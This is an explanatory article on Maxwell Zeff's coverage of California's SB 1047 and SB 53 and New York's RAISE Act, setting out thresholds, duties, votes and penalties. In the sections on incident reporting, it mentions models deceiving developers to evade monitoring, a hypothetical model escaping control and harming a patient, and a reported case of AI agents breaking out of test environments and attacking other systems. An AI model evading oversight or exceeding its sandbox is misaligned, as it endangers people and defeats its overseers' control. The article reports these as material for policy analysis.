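# Maxwell Zeff's reporting on US state AI safety laws: SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

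## Who is Maxwell Zeff, and what has he reported about state AI safety laws?

Maxwell Zeff is a technology journalist in San Francisco who writes about the business of artificial intelligence for the magazine WIRED. Since 2024, first at the news site TechCrunch and then at WIRED, he has also covered state bills meant to keep the most powerful AI models from causing disasters. These bills cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power. California's legislature passed the first bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. A narrower California bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, followed in December 2025. Congress has not enacted a similar law, so much of the fight over such rules has taken place in the states.

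Zeff was a technology reporter before he covered state AI safety laws. He earned a degree at the University of Massachusetts, interned at Bloomberg News and Connecticut Public Broadcasting, and worked as a production assistant at MSNBC, according to *TechCrunch hires Zeff as a senior writer* (Roush, 2024), a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News. He covered AI policy and content moderation at the technology site Gizmodo, and TechCrunch hired him in July 2024 to write about consumer news and AI. *Zeff departs TechCrunch for new opportunity* (Roush, 2025) announced his exit on October 31, 2025, and he started at WIRED on November 17. WIRED's executive editor, Brian Barrett, assigned him to cover the business of AI in a staff memo reprinted in *Wired hires features editor, AI reporter* (Roush, 2025). Barrett praised his scoops on startups and their leaders but did not mention state legislation.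 The bills were probably a sideline of that beat, since the companies he covered were lobbying over them.

### His reports in order

This chronology rests on public documents and on outlets that credit Zeff or his publications, not on a full reading of his articles.

- August 2024, TechCrunch: California lawmakers weaken SB 1047 ahead of its final votes.
- August 2024, TechCrunch: the California legislature passes SB 1047.
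- June 2025, TechCrunch: the New York legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- September 2025, TechCrunch: an interview with State Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53.
- November 2025: an interview with Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act.
- April 2026, WIRED: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, backs an Illinois bill (SB 3444) to limit AI developers' liability for catastrophes.
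- May 2026, WIRED: the Illinois legislature passes SB 315, a safety bill with mandatory outside audits.

Both interviews came at busy moments for their subjects. SB 53 passed its final vote on September 13, 2025 and became law on September 29, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). By then, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had become the first large AI company to endorse the bill, according to KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster. Bores learned on November 16 that a super PAC had made him its main target, as he recalled in *The Nation* (Bores, 2026). Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

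The evidence for these bylines is uneven. PulseAugur's *Illinois passes strongest US AI safety law with third-party audits*, a page on a news aggregator, prints Zeff's name beside the WIRED story on SB 315. Most outlets that pick up a story credit the publication but not the reporter, so it is easy to credit Zeff with stories he did not write. Rebecca Bellan, for instance, wrote TechCrunch's report on the signing of SB 53. Fortune (2026) credited WIRED with first reporting Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444, the bill OpenAI had backed, but did not name the reporter. Zeff is a reasonable guess because he had reported OpenAI's side of the dispute days earlier, but that is unconfirmed, so the story is not on the list.

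The outlets that credit these stories don't attribute any opinion on the bills to him either. The closest thing to one is WIRED's headline calling SB 315 "America's Strongest AI Safety Bill", but editors commonly write headlines, so that judgment may not be Zeff's. It is defensible in at least one respect. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, puts Illinois a step ahead of California and New York because it requires an annual independent audit.

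### How one story travelled

On August 15, 2024, SB 1047 cleared the California Assembly's Appropriations Committee with changes that Anthropic and others had proposed. TechCrunch reported the changes and got a statement from Wiener. By the next day, the Irish outlet Silicon Republic had quoted that statement in *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024), including Wiener's belief that "we've addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others". Citing TechCrunch, Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group that supported the bill, told readers in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that the bill's basic framework had survived. Neither article named Zeff in its text.

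Both accounts say the state attorney general lost the power to sue a developer for negligent safety practices before any catastrophe had happened, but they differ on which powers remained. Silicon Republic reported that the attorney general could still sue once a model had caused a catastrophe, and could also ask a company to stop an operation that looked dangerous. Consumer Watchdog wrote that the attorney general could now sue only after the event, and only for injunctive relief, meaning a court order to do or stop doing something. On Consumer Watchdog's account the bill is much weaker, because a company whose model had killed people would face an order to stop but no state penalty.

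The campaign for the bill published its own summary, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which lists under enforcement a limit on civil penalties for violations that do not result in harm. Penalties for harmful violations would then remain, which fits the Irish account better. Consumer Watchdog also said SB 1047 was heading for the Senate floor, but the next vote was in the Assembly, on August 28.

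So a credit to TechCrunch is good evidence that TechCrunch covered the story, but rather poor evidence of what the amended bill said. The same caution applies to later citations of news reports. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, relied on TechCrunch when it said that the RAISE Act did not require developers to build a "kill switch" into their models. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, a story for the business site Quartz, credited WIRED with the news of OpenAI's support.

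### Why the laws count operations, dollars and revenue

Much of the argument over these bills concerned which companies they would cover. The harms legislators feared would come from abilities that nobody can test until a model exists, and by then the developer may already have released it. Legislators therefore looked for something a developer can count beforehand.

Computing power is the obvious measure for deciding which models count as frontier models. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and models trained with more of them have generally been more capable. The developer also knows the approximate total in advance, because it has to book the hardware. The laws set the line for a frontier model at more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A supercomputer performing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to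 perform that many. Developers do so in months by running tens of thousands of specialised chips at once.

Engineers use a rule of thumb to estimate the figure for a standard language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold.

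SB 1047 added a second condition that training had to cost more than $100 million. This addressed the complaint that the bill would burden startups and universities. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and gave the cost minimum as its first reason.

Because a model had to meet both conditions, the bill's coverage depended on the price of computing. The two limits coincide at one dollar per 10^18 operations, when 10^26 operations cost $100 million. If computing gets cheaper, a developer can pass 10^26 operations and still spend less than $100 million, and the bill would not have covered its model. At half the price, the effective threshold doubles to 2 × 10^26 operations. A cost floor protects small developers, but unless someone adjusts it, it also exempts larger and larger models as chips improve.

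The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act also set a threshold in dollars, covering companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train advanced models. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act instead keep the 10^26 threshold for models and reserve their heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is easy to audit and gives some indication of which companies can afford a compliance department, but it is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing would fall below the revenue threshold, however powerful its models.

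Computing power is also an imperfect proxy. Better training methods let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models as capable as those it once covered. Defenders of the measure can fairly reply that no other is available before training starts.

### What a governor's signature or veto does

Three of the reports on Zeff's list announce that a legislature had passed a bill, but none of those bills was law yet. A state bill needs a majority in both chambers and then goes to the governor, whose signature makes it law. A veto blocks the bill unless both chambers override it, which takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber in California and New York and a three-fifths vote in each in Illinois.

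Newsom's veto on September 29, 2024 ended SB 1047, even though the Assembly had passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of all seats, not two-thirds of the votes cast, so the 80-seat Assembly would have needed 54 votes, six more than the bill had won. SB 53 passed the Senate by a similar margin a year later, 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it.

New York's procedure leaves more room for bargaining. Both chambers passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. The state constitution gives the governor 10 days to act, not counting Sundays, or 30 days if the legislature is out of session. But this period begins only when lawmakers send the governor the bill, which they can delay. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote in *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* that a decision could come as late as New Year's Eve and that Governor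 Kathy Hochul could ask for changes in exchange for her signature.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, on condition that the legislature pass "chapter amendments", a follow-up bill that rewrites parts of a law the governor has just approved. These brought the act closer to SB 53. News stories from June 2025, including Zeff's, therefore describe a version of the act that never took effect.

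The WIRED story reported that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker had said he would sign SB 315. He signed it on July 6, 2026, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

### How federal law can override a state

Federal law can override a state law even after it is signed, because the US Constitution makes valid federal statutes supreme over conflicting state laws. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can preempt state laws explicitly, by writing that no state may regulate a given subject. Preemption can also be implied, when a company cannot obey both laws at once or when a court finds that Congress meant its own rules to be the only ones.

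Congress can preempt state rules without replacing them. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to attach a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a large budget bill, which would have banned states from making or enforcing such laws during that period. Congress dropped the moratorium before passing the budget, according to *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Had the moratorium survived, New York could have passed the RAISE Act but would have been unable to enforce it.

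A president has less power over state AI laws than Congress does, because an executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state statute. In December 2025, President Trump therefore ordered agencies to challenge some of these laws in court and to attach conditions to certain federal funds.

States also use preemption to override their own cities' rules. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed preemption of local rules on frontier models among the provisions of SB 53, so a developer in San Francisco would follow state rules without also having to follow rules from the city's Board of Supervisors. AI companies make a similar argument for a single federal standard instead of fifty state ones.

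## What would SB 1047 have required, and why was it vetoed?

Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, lists three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. That version let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in its model. In June the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed removing this exemption. After its removal, the bill applied the same duties to every developer of a large enough model.

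### What developers would have had to do

The duties applied to "covered models", those above both the 10^26-operation and the $100 million thresholds. In its final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At a price of $100 million per 10^26 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $30 million, so the $10 million threshold would have mattered only once prices had fallen by two-thirds.

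A state agency would have revised the operation counts every year from 2027. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as any of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
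- the same level of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a human did it
- other harms of comparable gravity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

SB 1047 would have required the developer, before training began, to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have asked for the full one.

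Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep test records that let a third party repeat the tests. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would then have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, file a statement of compliance every year and, from January 2026, pay for an annual third-party audit.

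The bill would have protected employees from retaliation if they took concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner. This protection would have covered concerns about dangerous models below the size thresholds, even if the employer had broken no law. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, supported the bill partly for this reason. In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, he said that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. He believed the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

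The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, those maximums are about $10 million and $30 million. Those sums are small next to $500 million in damage, but the attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

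### What changed in August 2024

Zeff covered the August amendments for TechCrunch. Many of them match requests Anthropic (2024) made in a July 23 letter. The company argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so the state should let developers choose their own precautions and hold them responsible for bad outcomes. As evidence, it said its leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, and the first product launch under that policy still exposed many ambiguities.

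| Anthropic's request in July | The final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency took over its main duties |
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly: penalties required harm or imminent risk, but court orders did not |
| Count the quality of a protocol when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Yes |
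| Remove the penalty of perjury | Yes |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Yes |
| Exempt fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly: $10 million |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No, still 72 hours |
| Remove "other grave harms" from the definition of critical harm | No |

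These ideas had sources besides Anthropic. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also attacked the perjury clause, and Wiener had already told an audience at the startup incubator Y Combinator that he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division.

That division would have been a new state office to review developers' certifications, issue safety standards and advise the attorney general on violations. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the existing Government Operations Agency would instead have taken over three of its jobs: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. A Board of Frontier Models, enlarged from five members to nine, would have overseen that work. Ari Kagan, a co-founder of the AI company Momentum and a backer of the bill, told CalMatters (2024) that losing the division weakened the bill, though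 he still supported it.

The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". A developer would have had to take the care that a reasonable person would take in its position, which is the usual test in negligence cases, rather than show that its protocol gave assurance against unreasonable risk.

An example shows how the attorney general's powers changed. Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing power to train a covered model and releases it in March 2026. The developer's protocol includes no serious test of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody has been harmed, and no threat is imminent.

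Under the July 3 version of SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued a developer for up to $15 million for a first violation and up to $45 million for a later one. A court could have ordered the developer to change the model or shut it down only if there was actual harm or an imminent risk.

Under the final text, the attorney general could not have collected a penalty but could have asked a court to order the developer to fix its protocol or withdraw the model. The court might well have refused, since California courts grant such orders only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. If the violation later led to a death, the attorney general could have sought the $15 million penalty and damages.

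So the attorney general lost the power to fine a careless developer before any harm occurred, but could still sue for a court order at that stage. Anthropic complained that this remaining power was still "a vector for overreach".

### Who supported the final bill?

Anthropic (2024) cautiously supported the amended bill on August 21. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. One benefit he stressed was that the bill would encourage companies to be honest about their safety policies. Several leading developers already had policies like the ones it required, but he saw nothing to stop a company from misleading the public about them.

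Elon Musk, who then ran the AI company xAI, wrote on his social network X on August 26 that California should probably pass the bill, since he had long favoured regulating AI like any other potentially dangerous product. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, also supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed it.

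Although their employers opposed the bill, some employees at Meta, OpenAI and Google signed a letter backing it, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers also wrote to criticise that company's opposition.

### Would it have hurt startups?

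Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener a long list of objections on August 2, before the amendments. It argued that the $100 million threshold would protect few startups, because several in its portfolio had raised more than that. Supporters replied that the vast majority of startups would fall outside the bill.

The supporters were right, because the threshold counted only the cost of computing power for one model, not a company's total funding, and a startup that raises $100 million also has to pay its staff. Andreessen Horowitz was also wrong to warn that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law. The safety duties applied only to a "developer," meaning a company that trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. But the firm was right that the July text had no dollar minimum for fine-tuning, and the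 amendments added one.

A letter circulated by Y Combinator and signed by more than 130 startup founders warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener disputed this. Perjury requires a wilful falsehood, so an honest failure to foresee misuse would not have been a crime. Andreessen Horowitz argued more persuasively that the perjury clause would have made executives swear to guesses about future harms, and that their lawyers would have told them to list every conceivable risk. The final bill had no perjury clause, so neither objection applied to it.

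Meta objected that the bill demanded compliance with standards that did not exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, similarly wrote in a letter that firms would have to adhere to guidance that nobody had yet written (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The bill actually told developers to "consider" such guidance and left them to write their own protocols. Still, a judge would eventually have had to decide what counted as reasonable care in a field with few settled practices, and developers could not have known the answer in advance.

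These objections continued after the amendments. On August 23, a business coalition wrote in a letter published by the trade group CCIA (2024) that the changes "fail to address the vast majority of the bill’s core concerns", beginning with liability.

### Would it have discouraged open models?

Some developers, including Meta, release open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Lofgren feared that these developers would stop if the law held them responsible for what other people did with the models. She also thought a shutdown requirement would deter entrepreneurs from building products on a model that its developer could switch off.

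Wiener replied that the shutdown duty covered only models in the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz correctly pointed out that the July text applied this limit only to modified copies, not to covered models. The final text applied it to covered models too, so a developer would not have needed a way to shut down a copy that someone else had downloaded.

The bill's defenders pointed to another amendment, under which a developer would be liable for misuse only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm, and not if a malicious user could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. This narrowed developers' responsibility, but they still had to consider how outsiders might modify their models, and they cannot recall an open model after release. The final definition of a modified copy made the extent of that responsibility less clear. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned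 copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which looks like a drafting mistake.

The objection was therefore strong for the few companies able to release open models of this size, but very weak for the startups that used them. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The best open models are now Chinese, even though the bill failed.

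### Should California have left this to Congress?

OpenAI (2024) objected to SB 1047 mainly because it was a state law. In a letter of August 21, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were matters of national security and belonged with federal agencies. He wrote that states would compete with those agencies for scarce experts, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

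Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That is nearly true, since Kwon objected to state officials enforcing the safety protocols but did not call any of the duties unworkable. Wiener also told CalMatters that he would have preferred a federal law and probably would not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had passed one, but he considered Congress paralysed.

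The bill also gave way wherever federal law preempted it, and it required state guidance and audit rules to be consistent with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI's fear of a patchwork of state laws was reasonable, but Congress could have ended the patchwork at any time by passing its own law.

Google also warned that the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Wiener recalled similar predictions about the state's 2018 privacy law, but the industry stayed after it passed. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the bill did not say a developer had to do business in California to be covered. Courts presume that a state's laws do not apply outside its borders, so a company might have avoided the law by leaving the state. The final text still did not include this requirement.

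### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. It approved the amended version on August 29, a day after the Assembly. Nine senators voted against it this time, according to Tech Policy Press, even though the bill was now weaker. News stories from that week may give slightly different totals. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the Assembly vote as 49 to 15 instead of 48 to 16 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, probably because California lets members change their votes afterwards if the result stays the same.

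Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives, including Lofgren, had written to Newsom on August 15 urging him to veto the bill, a request OpenAI noted with approval. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, but he rejected OpenAI's main argument in his veto message (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that California had a role in regulating AI's national security risks and might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

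Newsom objected to how the bill chose which models to cover. Covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", he wrote, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill's rules did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

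Newsom was right that the bill had a gap. The statute set a minimum training cost of $100 million, so the state agency could not have extended the rules to a cheaper model, however dangerous. A small model trained on biological data might have cost far less. That was a reason to cover more models, but the veto left the large ones uncovered too.

The complaint about basic functions is less convincing. Regulating by use makes sense for software that screens job applicants or recommends medical treatment, because the harm comes from that use. It works less well for the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because someone could ask an ordinary chatbot for help with a pathogen. The bill also placed its safety duties on the company that developed a model, so a shop that used the model to answer customers' emails would not have had those duties.

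SB 1047 considered both size and risk, using size to decide which developers had to run tests and then risk to decide whether they could release the model. Newsom did not propose another way to decide which models needed testing.

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, although it also used computing power to determine which models it covered.

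## What do SB 53 and the RAISE Act require?

The experts Newsom enlisted after his veto published their report in June 2025. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which AI companies design and disclose their own precautions and the state has some way to check. SB 53 follows much of that advice. Three of the experts, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, welcomed the law in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

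SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act originally closely resembled SB 1047, but the final version is nearly identical to SB 53.

### What must developers publish in California?

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained a frontier model or started to train one, regardless of the training cost. The statute, which the AI law archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. But the company itself must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power, so a startup that adapts a downloaded model is not covered.

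Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers. The $500 million threshold is based on revenue from the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue, so a small lab owned by a technology giant counts as a large developer.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must cover, among other things, how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, chooses precautions, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these topics. A company can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives companies an incentive to promise less, because they have to follow what they publish.

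Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, covering basics such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

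### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

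Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

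The developer ordinarily has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The whistleblower rules, which are narrower than SB 1047's, protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report concerns about a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law.

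The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Some summaries give a higher figure, probably because an earlier draft allowed $10 million. Only the attorney general can sue for it, and it applies only to large frontier developers. For the smallest of these developers, $1 million is just under 0.2% of annual revenue.

### What did California drop?

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to build a way to shut its model down, hire an auditor or show that it took reasonable care. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, but the law does not impose that duty. A developer may even release a model it found dangerous in its own tests, as long as its framework allows this and it publishes a truthful summary. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which understates the difference.

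SB 53 also lost provisions as it moved through the legislature. An earlier draft that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed would have required audits, but only from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Later amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made assessments of internal use confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. They also limited some categories of incident to those that caused harm. One change broadened the bill by lowering the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50.

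### The two versions of the RAISE Act

The bill Zeff covered for TechCrunch in June 2025 was much tougher than the law New York ended up with. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to put safeguards in place and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat their tests.

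ASIS International correctly repeated TechCrunch's point that the June text did not require a "kill switch". But it also said that a qualified third party would have to review safety plans. The bill that passed had no such rule, and ASIS may have been describing an earlier draft.

The June text also covered smaller models made by distillation if the computing cost more than $5 million. Distillation means using a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act have no equivalent provision, so a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations falls outside their publication rules, however capable it is. Newsom objected to a similar gap when he vetoed SB 1047.

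Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 and the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole article with one taken largely from SB 53 and removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment.

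| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Same as SB 53 |
| Harm | Mass casualties or, in some cases, $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
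| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | None | January 1, 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

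The RAISE Act kept some advantages over SB 53. Its sponsors listed several in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, including the shorter deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and a dedicated office that developers pay for. The office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements, without the state passing another law. Unlike SB 53, the act creates no whistleblower protections.

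That office, part of the Department of Financial Services, has had little time to prepare. Its first full-time hire came only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Newsday, 2026). On November 10 the office opened an online portal where large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027 (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

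To register, a large developer must file a statement naming its main owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. It may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing. The office's own penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed, a trivial amount for a company of this size. The operating ban and the public list of registered companies probably matter more.

### One company under four texts

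Suppose a company spends $120 million on computing power to train one model, using more than 10^26 operations. It earns $50 million a year and has no larger affiliate.

SB 1047 would have applied in full, requiring the company to test the model, build a shutdown capability and pay for audits. A first violation that caused harm could have cost it $12 million, or 10% of its computing bill. The June version of the RAISE Act would also have applied in full, with a maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation.

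Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the same company is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need a safety framework and doesn't have to publish test results or, in New York, register. Neither act lets the attorney general fine it for ignoring the duties it does have, although in California an employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

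Suppose a company with $5 billion in revenue trains an equally large model for $80 million. SB 1047 and the June RAISE text would not have covered that model because it cost too little, while the two enacted laws apply in full.

### When must a developer report a loss of control?

Suppose a model escapes its developer's control in 2027 and disables hospital equipment, injuring a patient. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, engineers find logs that give them good reason to believe this has happened. They confirm it on Friday, March 5.

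New York's 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, before the engineers are certain. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, but the statute doesn't define discovery. The deadline would be March 16 if the developer discovered the incident on Monday, or March 20 if on Friday. In either state, if the engineers discover that the incident poses an imminent risk to someone's life, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority.

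The rules are much weaker when nobody gets hurt. Under both enacted laws, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* for CalMatters. Such an escape might still qualify if the model had deceived its developer, but only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test meant to provoke it.

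The June RAISE text would have been more likely to cover such an escape. It required reports of autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and of critical failures of a developer's controls, as long as the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Restricting reports to actual injuries was a serious mistake in laws meant to give the state early warning, because a harmless escape can reveal the same weakness as a deadly one.

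The public will learn little about individual incidents, because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised annual summaries. California will start publishing these in January 2027 and New York a year later.

### What did the AI companies want?

In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

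The final law allows a small part of this. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting rules at least roughly as strict as California's, and a developer may then follow those instead. The European code does not qualify, and no other rules can replace the safety framework. This seems a reasonable compromise, since California could hardly enforce promises a company had made to someone else.

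Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025. It would have preferred a federal law, but it argued that without disclosure rules, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programmes. The bill also partly matched Anthropic's position on SB 1047, which was that developers should choose their own precautions and be held responsible for bad outcomes. SB 53 lets developers choose their precautions but does very little to hold them responsible for outcomes, since a company whose model kills people faces no new liability for the deaths. Zeff interviewed Wiener for TechCrunch the same month.

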